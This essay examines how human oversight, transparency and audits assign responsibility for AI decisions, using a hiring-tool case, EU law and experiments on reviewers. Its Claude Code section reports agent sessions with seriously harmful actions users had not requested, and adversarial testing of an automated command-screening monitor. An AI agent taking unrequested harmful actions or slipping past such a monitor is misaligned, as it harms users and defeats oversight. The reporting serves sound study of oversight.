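# Human oversight, transparency and audits as ways of attributing responsibility for AI decisions

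## What it takes to attribute a decision, and how AI makes it harder

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare payment or a medical test. When such a decision does harm, it is often unclear who should answer for it, because several people and organisations contributed and none of them chose the outcome directly. Lawmakers, companies and researchers usually propose three remedies. Human oversight puts a person in a position to check, approve or stop what the system does. Transparency means telling people how the system works, in general or in a particular case. An audit is a structured test of the system against stated criteria. All three also serve other purposes, such as catching errors, but they succeed in attributing responsibility only if they connect a harmful outcome to someone who can properly answer for it.

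Suppose an employer uses a screening tool to score job applications. A software vendor trained the tool on records of past hiring, and an outside auditor checked it before the vendor sold it to the employer. Regulators would call the vendor the *provider* and the employer the *deployer*. The tool gives one applicant a low score, marking them down for a two-year break in employment. A recruiter whose job is to review such scores approves the rejection, and the applicant gets a form letter. The rejection was a mistake, because the applicant could have done the job well.

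It is unclear whom the applicant should complain to, because the vendor, employer, recruiter and auditor can each say another was responsible, and all four may be telling the truth. The vendor supplied a score, and will point out that the employer chose the cut-off and made the decision. The employer bought a product with a clean audit report. The recruiter had a long queue of files and saw a number with no reasons. The auditor tested the tool on a sample, against criteria agreed with the vendor, and never came across this applicant.

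### Attribution, answerability, accountability and liability

Attributing a decision is hard partly because "responsible" covers several relations. *Attribution*, or imputability, means linking an outcome to a person or organisation that must answer for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and ask who can be A. People and institutions can. An AI system can cause things and have tasks, but on their account it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. "The algorithm rejected you" may therefore describe the causes fairly without attributing the decision to anyone.

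*Answerability* means being the one whom others can rightly ask to explain and justify a decision. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment, and whether it requires fault depends on the law. *Accountability* goes beyond answerability because it requires an audience with some power. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a "relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

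Much then depends on who the forum is. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes the account an agent owes to whoever delegated the work from the account a wrongdoer owes to the people harmed. It gives the example of the World Bank, which political scientists have found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. The screening vendor may be in the same position, because it reports to the employer every quarter under a detailed contract, while the applicant does not know its name.

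In the hiring case, one of the four notions can easily apply without the others. The recruiter is answerable for approving the rejection, yet may owe the applicant no money. The employer may be liable for what its staff did even if no manager did anything blameworthy. The vendor's model did much to produce the outcome, but if the applicant cannot question the vendor, that contribution leads to no accountability. A court could order compensation without anyone explaining why the score was low.

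### Cause, control and knowledge

Before blaming any of the four, most philosophers would want to know whether that party contributed to the outcome, had some control over it, and knew or should have known what was happening. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, a survey of the debate about AI, Oimann and Tollon (2025) list causality, intention, control and knowledge as conditions for responsibility, and note that standard theories require most of them. Intention matters little in the hiring case, where nobody meant to turn away a good candidate and the most likely fault is carelessness. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) add that a lack of control or knowledge excuses people only if it is not their own fault. For example, a recruiter who never opened the tool's instructions is not excused by not knowing what they say.

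Causal contribution is the easiest condition to meet, which is a problem because several parties can meet it at once. Porter and colleagues suggest a threshold test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The low score, the employer's cut-off and the recruiter's approval were together enough to produce the rejection, and no two of them would have been enough without the third. So the vendor, the employer and the recruiter all count as causes. If the employer would not have bought the tool without the audit report, the auditor does too, and the applicant is left with four candidates for responsibility even though the test is working as it should.

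Political theorists described this difficulty in government well before anyone raised it about AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the whole body collectively. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge officials personally, by what their own acts brought about (a causal criterion) and by whether they acted willingly and with knowledge (a volitional one). Each criterion allows its own excuses. The recruiter can say that any colleague would have clicked the same button (a causal excuse) or that the screen showed only a number (a volitional one).

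A long chain of contributors also divides control and knowledge among many people. The vendor's engineers know what was in the training data but never see the applicant. The recruiter sees the application without seeing the data, and the managers who chose the cut-off may have looked at neither. Together, these people may have known everything needed to prevent the mistake, without any one of them knowing enough to do so.

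One response to the problem of many hands is to accept that people may have to account for a wrong even if they are not to blame for it. Lechterman finds this idea in Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 study of accountability in a computerised society. In her view, being responsible for a wrong is enough to make someone accountable for it, but people can also have to account for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did. Other philosophers hold that people are accountable only for what they are responsible for. If Nissenbaum is right, the applicant may demand an account from the employer without first working out whose fault the score was.

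### Machines that learn

Learned behaviour makes decisions harder to attribute, however many people are involved. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how societies ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which gives the operator control by explaining what to expect from the machine. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

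Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagined an office lift that constantly adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, and no one in the building did anything wrong. Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for such cases, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

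A programmer who writes every line of a program knows how it works and can correct it, so the programmer is responsible for its errors. A neural network, Matthias wrote, stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people have to infer its behaviour by testing it. If the system keeps learning during use, the test results soon go out of date. Such a system learns partly by making errors, so its maker has to allow them.

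Lang and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that systems that learn as they operate make human control and prediction very difficult, sometimes impossible. The second is that a person is morally responsible for a system's actions only if someone can sufficiently control and predict it. Together they imply a responsibility gap, but its extent depends on how much control and prediction is sufficient, and Matthias required a great deal. He gave no weight to statistical knowledge. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run very close to their best performance does not guarantee against an error, so in his view it does not help to establish responsibility. By that standard, a vendor who knows that its tool wrongly rejects three good applicants in every hundred would not be responsible for any of those rejections, which is hard to accept.

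The screening tool also doesn't fully match Matthias's examples. If the vendor trains it once and then freezes it, someone can test the exact version the employer will run. But part of his argument still poses a problem, because no one wrote a rule about breaks in employment, and quite possibly no one knew that the tool had learned one.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias was concerned mainly with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are at least four responsibility gaps, with different causes, and that systems that don't learn can also produce them.

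The *culpability gap*, which Matthias described, arises when a wrong occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from many other drivers, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. A crash may be avoidable even though no individual among them could have predicted or prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if this becomes routine, those with a ready excuse will have less reason to take care, victims will be less likely to get compensation, and people may turn their anger on a scapegoat.

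The *moral accountability gap* concerns the everyday ability to answer a "why" question, whether or not anyone is assigning blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it. A recruiter who relies on AI faces a similar problem when a rejected applicant calls to ask why. Both opaque models and commercial secrecy contribute to this gap, since companies often keep users from seeing mechanisms that their own developers understand.

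A *public accountability gap* can also arise when the decision-maker is a public body. Officials who deal with citizens face to face used to have considerable discretion. Automated systems move much of it to the programmers who translate legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. The public rarely sees their work, and they often work for private contractors who do not answer to voters. In the hiring case, this gap can arise only if the employer is a public body, such as a city council.

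The *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent future harm. Some people do not recognise this duty. For example, a product manager at the vendor may sincerely believe that fair hiring is the customer's business. Others recognise the duty but cannot fulfil it, like a recruiter who knows that scores need questioning but has had no training and has a daily quota to meet.

Because the gaps differ, a measure that closes one can leave the others open. A good explanation of the score would let the recruiter answer the applicant's question, but it would not settle whether anybody was at fault. Compensation would help the applicant but might not change what the product manager believes.

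### The case that there is no special gap

Several philosophers think this worry is overdone. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case in which no one is responsible for what an autonomous system does, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He describes an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not have controlled or predicted its movements once it was on its way, but is plainly responsible for failing to take reasonable care. Responsibility is even clearer in cases of recklessness or malice. So if gaps exist, they can arise only where everyone took due care and harm still occurred, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say which cases these are. He does not rule such cases out, but he sees little danger that they would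 weaken the incentive to be careful, since careless people would still be open to blame, claims for damages and punishment.

Königs credits the point about negligence to earlier writers, including Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, whom he counts among those who deny that gaps emerge at all. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that some of the harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators can be blamed for the others. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Oimann and Tollon discuss, addresses the disputed premise about control. He argues that a military commander may have no control over the particular harm an autonomous weapon does but does control the risk of harm, which can be enough for responsibility.

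Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, treats responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. As Oimann and Tollon read him, our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible, and these practices can adapt to new technology, so there is no fixed list of capacities that AI might leave unmet. The weakness of any such view is that practices can be unjust. Small children would not become blameworthy if everyone started to blame them. Defenders usually answer that the blame must also be fitting, which brings back some of the argument about what people could control and know.

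Those who believe in responsibility gaps have replied to the sceptics. Some sceptics compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse despite all reasonable precautions, without anyone thinking that ethics has broken down. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes someone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges, which lawyers still dispute. Lang and colleagues offer the kind of case that Königs asks for. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than the radiologist's classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist defers to the system and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer, although deferring was arguably the careful thing to do. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne attacks Königs's fallback position, arguing that it makes no sense to accept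 that gaps exist and then be indifferent to them.

The radiologist's case is strong and suggests that some gaps are real. But the sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about the screening tool. Although the vendor could not have foreseen this particular rejection, it could have anticipated that a tool trained on past hiring might penalise career breaks, and it could have tested for that. In most plausible versions of the case, somebody failed to do something they should have done.

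It is harder to find out who is responsible. Königs keeps the problem of many hands out of his example by stipulating that a single engineer designed, built, programmed and operated the vehicle. In the applicant's case, several people could be responsible. The vendor may have skipped a test, or may have warned against using the tool for this kind of post and been ignored by the employer. The employer may have set the cut-off absurdly high to save time. The recruiter may have approved two hundred rejections in an hour, or the auditor may have tested for the wrong thing. Telling these possibilities apart takes facts about settings, warnings, test results and working conditions, and the applicant has almost none of them. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes to split the notion of a gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".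 In hiring, most of the harm comes from the epistemic problem of finding out who is responsible. This problem also weakens Königs's reassurance about incentives, because the prospect of blame deters careless people only if they expect someone to trace the carelessness to them.

### What each tool is meant to restore

Each of the three remedies addresses one of these shortages. Human review is meant to restore control by giving a named person the power to stop a bad output. Transparency is meant to restore knowledge, so that the recruiter can judge a score and the applicant can contest it. Audits are meant to supply evidence of how the tool behaves and whether its maker took reasonable care.

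These measures may not succeed. Matthias already doubted human review, giving the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He observed that if an expert could supervise every such machine, nobody would need the machine. Employers likewise buy screening tools so that recruiters can spend less time on each file.

Anyone judging one of these tools can ask whether it identifies someone, whether that person had control and knowledge, and whether anything follows for them or the organisation behind them, such as a duty to explain, to correct the decision or to pay. The recruiter's name on the rejection identifies someone, at least on paper. But if the recruiter had thirty seconds and a bare score, they may be no more than what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little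 control. A legislature can impose a duty to pay without proof of fault, through strict liability, but the applicant would still need to know whom to claim against.

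## Human review of AI decisions, and how much control reviewers have

An employer may have a recruiter review a screening tool's output so that a person makes the final decision about each applicant. How much this achieves depends partly on the recruiter's place in the process. Engineers describe this place in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until they approve, *on the loop* if it acts by itself while they watch and may step in, and *out of the loop* if they have no part once it is running. The recruiter here is in the loop. If the tool sent out rejections every night unless somebody stopped them, the recruiter would be on the loop.

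These labels describe a reviewer's position, but a reviewer in that position may not be able to do much. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar. Someone on the loop does little else. A recruiter in the loop with two hundred approvals to get through before lunch is really monitoring too, even though the system has to wait for each approval.

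### What EU law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

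*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) in Case C‑634/21* (2023) made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 just by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the case, which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit-scoring company involved. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

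The German court that referred the case foresaw that SCHUFA, which knew how it had arrived at the score, would not have to explain it because SCHUFA said it had made no decision. The lender had made the decision but lacked the information to explain the score. A rejected job applicant faces the same problem if the vendor says the employer made the decision and the employer has only a number.

According to the CJEU's 2023 press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision, and so prohibited in principle, to the extent that the clients give it "a determining role" in granting credit. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, highlights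 the CJEU's observation that an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

The ruling therefore shifts responsibility from those who use a score towards those who produce it. If recruiters nearly always follow a hiring score, there is a good argument that the score was the decision and that its producer has to account for it. This argument may not extend to a software vendor that handles applicants' data purely on the employer's instructions, since its legal status may differ from that of SCHUFA, which kept its own records on consumers. It is also unclear how often a recruiter would have to disagree with the score before it stopped being decisive. An employer might be tempted to avoid Article 22 by having its recruiters overturn a few scores just to raise the disagreement rate, which would not help applicants whose files nobody read.

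The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decisions are automated and design its oversight accordingly. It cites the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human formally makes but a system largely determines. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's assessments.

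The GDPR makes human involvement matter without describing what a competent reviewer looks like. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

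- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

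The five abilities reasonably describe a reviewer with some control. The recruiter who sees only a score formally has the fourth ability but probably lacks the first and third. The article is mainly about what providers must build or specify, but employers control much of what makes reviewers careless. For example, none of the five abilities concerns how many files a recruiter has to clear in an hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the second item on the list, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that regulators will find it hard to enforce the duty to make people "aware" of it. The Act sets out deployers' duties elsewhere.

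No employer has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards, on quality management, by the time the timeline was updated in October 2026.

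The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys a screening tool in 2027 and keeps using the same design could use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

### Tracking and tracing

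Even a reviewer with all five abilities may not give anyone the kind of control that supports attributing responsibility. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they called *meaningful human control*, which Baum and colleagues restate. *Tracking* means that the system would behave differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people were different. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

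The hiring case fails the tracking condition if the employer wants people who can do the job, because the tool's score depended on the applicant's break in employment and not on their ability. A recruiter who reads files properly can fix this by making the outcome depend on ability again. The case fails the tracing condition because the recruiter, who is well placed to answer for the rejection, does not understand the tool, while the vendor's engineers, who do, have no say in how this employer uses it.

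Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later refined this account by separating reasons according to how close they are to the action. An automated car can respond perfectly to *proximal* reasons, such as the need to brake for a pedestrian, and still ignore a *distal* one, such as the passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The same can happen in recruitment. Each rejection may have a defensible proximal reason (the post was senior, another candidate had more recent experience), while over a year the employer rejects nearly everyone who has taken time out to care for a child, against its own declared policy. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice this pattern.

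Tracking also has a weakness as a way of attributing decisions. Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that some reasons apply to everybody. The employer, the vendor and the applicant can all have reason to want capable people hired, so a tool's response to ability would not settle who its decisions should be attributed to. Baum and colleagues answer that only the reasons a person has because of a role count, such as a supervisor's reason to make time for students. That seems right for the recruiter and the hiring manager, whose roles are fairly clear, but it depends on somebody having defined the roles beforehand.

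### Putting a number on the reviewer's share

Neither condition is easy to measure. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, attempted something narrower, a measure of how far a human caused an outcome that human and machine produced together. They built it on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, and demonstrated it on autonomous weapons. In its simplest form, such a measure takes the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows the machine's output, and divides it by all the uncertainty there was:

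human share = H(outcome | machine's output) ÷ H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, measured in bits. If an outcome is "reject" with probability p and "accept" otherwise, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. A recruiter who always follows the tool has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation knows the result.

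Now suppose the tool recommends rejecting half of the applicants and the recruiter overturns 3 per cent of its recommendations at random. The recruiter still rejects half of the applicants, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who predicts the recruiter's decision from the recommendation will be wrong 3 per cent of the time. That leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty, so the recruiter's share is 0.19. A recruiter who overturns 20 per cent has a share of 0.72. The share also depends on what proportion of applicants the tool recommends rejecting, as the last column shows.

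| Recommendations overturned at random | Share if the tool rejects half | Share if the tool rejects nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the tool rejects nearly everyone, outcomes are less uncertain, so the same few reversals account for a larger share of the uncertainty. If the tool always recommends the same thing, all the variation in outcomes comes from the reviewer, and the reviewer's share is 1, however rarely they intervene.

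The measure is useful mainly for showing how little a reviewer may contribute while formally making every decision. It cannot show whether they did the job well. A recruiter who tosses a coin for each file has a share of 1, while one who reverses every recommendation has a share of 0, because the tool's recommendation still predicts the result perfectly. A recruiter who studies each file and agrees with the tool because it is right also has a share close to 0, as does one who never opens a file. If the applicant's lawyer found that the recruiter had approved 98 per cent of rejections, that alone would not prove neglect.

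Douer and Meyer call the model an initial step. It assumes that the behaviour of human and machine stays the same over time and that whoever does the calculation knows the characteristics of both. It is also normative, giving the share of responsibility a human ought to have based on what each party can do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) later compared the model's predictions with shares measured in an experiment, and treated how responsible people feel as a separate, psychological matter.

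### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

A better test of a reviewer is whether their presence reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight this way and warns that badly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control" in which people have the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, is close to the hiring example. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants.

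The applicants were real people. The researchers had recruited 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and to play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality and were somewhat less accurate (for hiring, 85 per cent against 91).

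Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, picked one from each, and was paid according to how one of those picks had performed. A third of them had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its overall grade and its grade for every characteristic. The researchers also told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and that the fair one had been built to avoid this. In terms of Article 14, these reviewers knew the system's main limitation, could see how it had arrived at its output, and were free to disregard that output.

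The professionals followed the two AIs to the same degree. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Human review did not prevent the biased system from producing biased choices, even though nobody had hidden the bias.

This result is odd because the participants often went against the AI. Even when it clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by following its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. On the simple measure above, reviewers who depart from the recommendation 45 per cent of the time have a share of about 0.99, which is close to the most causal influence they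 could have. The discrimination still shaped the overall result, because a modest effect in the same direction on every choice is enough to shift it. The participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as strongly with an AI as without one.

The setting was artificial: the task was adding numbers, nobody's career was at stake, and some participants questioned the choice of characteristics. But follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that the results might be no better in real workplaces. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been correct.

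The EDPS describes a related problem of authority, which is that staff may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences for themselves if it turns out to have been right. A recruiter who advances a low-scoring applicant takes a visible personal risk, whereas one who approves a mistaken rejection will probably never hear of it, since the employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

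The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment ignored much good advice, but reviewers can also accept bad advice. The EDPS reports a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced readers were susceptible too. Neither group relied on the system according to how good its advice was, even though a reviewer's job is to pick out the bad recommendations.

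### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

The largest recent test of whether reviewers notice errors comes from software development. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an AI agent, which is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before running a command, which is human-in-the-loop oversight in the strictest sense. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default, and gave its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

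Anthropic's records of actual use showed that people approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure doesn't show how carefully people reviewed them, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced one ordinary request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time. The automated check, a model that classifies commands, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests, while the automated check did not get worse.

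The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the check had let through. On these figures, having a human review the commands that the check let through would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 and still missed 110. People might look more carefully if they saw only a few requests a day, but the experiment offers no evidence on that.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was defending a product change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar environment with no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The gap is so wide that I expect most of it would remain in a more natural setting, though the exact figures might differ.

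Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because another AI model graded the harm.

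The experiment's method may matter more for attributing responsibility than its headline figure. Planting a known error distinguishes reviewers who agree for good reasons from those who aren't looking, which neither an approval rate nor Douer and Meyer's measure can do. An employer could add a few clearly qualified applicants with artificially low scores to each recruiter's queue. If recruiters approved most of those rejections, the employer could hardly keep calling their review a safeguard. The decline over a session also undermines the assumption that a reviewer's behaviour stays constant. A recruiter may review an applicant's file better at nine in the morning than at noon.

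### Changing what people review, and when

One proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice. A recruiter would read the application and record a view before seeing the score. Any disagreement would then be visible, and the recruiter would have their own reasons to give the applicant. However, a recruiter who assesses every file from scratch saves no time. Neither of the two large studies tested this proposal. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants beforehand which characteristics they valued, but then showed them the AI's grades together with each pair of applicants.

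Another option is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole piece of work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with a plan. However, these figures come from ordinary use, and users were not randomly assigned to review plans or individual requests. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rejection rate does not show that people catch more dangers this way.

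In hiring, the larger decision might be the cut-off score or the pattern of rejections over a month. Gaube and colleagues call reviewing decisions at this level *systemic* oversight, as distinct from correcting single outputs in real time. A manager who looked at five hundred rejections together could notice that career breaks kept appearing, which no recruiter could see from one file, but the employer would already have sent the rejection letters.

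Using another automated system for routine checks is the remedy with the most test results. Besides the comparison with human testers, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the check with synthetic examples. After improvements, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The check returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such a check may well prevent more harm than a tired human reviewer does. But it also removes the person who would have approved the action, so responsibility for anything it misses has to be attributed to whoever built the check or chose to rely on it.

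Baum and colleagues want people to exercise much of their control before an AI agent acts. An agent may take dozens of small steps an hour. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and a review of only the overall pattern may happen too late. Under what they call *anticipatory oversight*, the person who delegates the work writes a "normative agenda" in advance. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

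Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers mentoring students part of the job and would not have approved of this pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it. An agenda could give students priority from the start, or require the agent to check with the research leader after turning away a certain number of them. The employer in the hiring case could likewise forbid the vendor's tool from marking anyone down for a career break alone, and require it to send every borderline score to a recruiter, who would then have far fewer files and more time for each.

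The agenda helps with attribution because somebody has set the limits and can explain them. Baum and colleagues think this person should answer for what follows, even without being at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. Review during the work is still needed, since the agenda's stopping conditions determine when a human has to step in.

Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether people who set limits in advance prevent more harm than people who approve actions one by one. Anthropic's usage data give some reason for doubt. Claude Code lets users write rules about which commands may run without asking, which is a simple way to set limits in advance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written such a rule, and many of the rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. People who are tired of being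 interrupted apparently give up control in advance as readily as they click through requests. Such limits help only if someone checks how broad they are, and an employer under pressure to fill posts is also tempted to make them broad and not review them.

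## When the human reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot reliably catch a system's errors may still have to answer for them. If a rejected job applicant complains, the employer can find out within minutes which recruiter approved the rejection. Finding out why the screening tool gave the applicant a low score could take months and require the vendor's help. An employer under pressure to name someone will probably name the recruiter, even if the recruiter had little to do with the score.

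In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame when a technology fails. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation instead.

### How blame reaches the nearest person

Elish developed the idea partly from aviation. Pilots of highly automated aircraft spend more time monitoring systems than flying, but a US regulation that has not changed for decades still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. When something fails, the pilot is easier to blame than the engineers, because the pilot was there and had the legal duty, while the engineers made their choices years earlier and few people outside the company know who they are.

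Certification can also shift blame to the pilot. US regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. People are bad at taking over suddenly, but if the handover causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found at fault.

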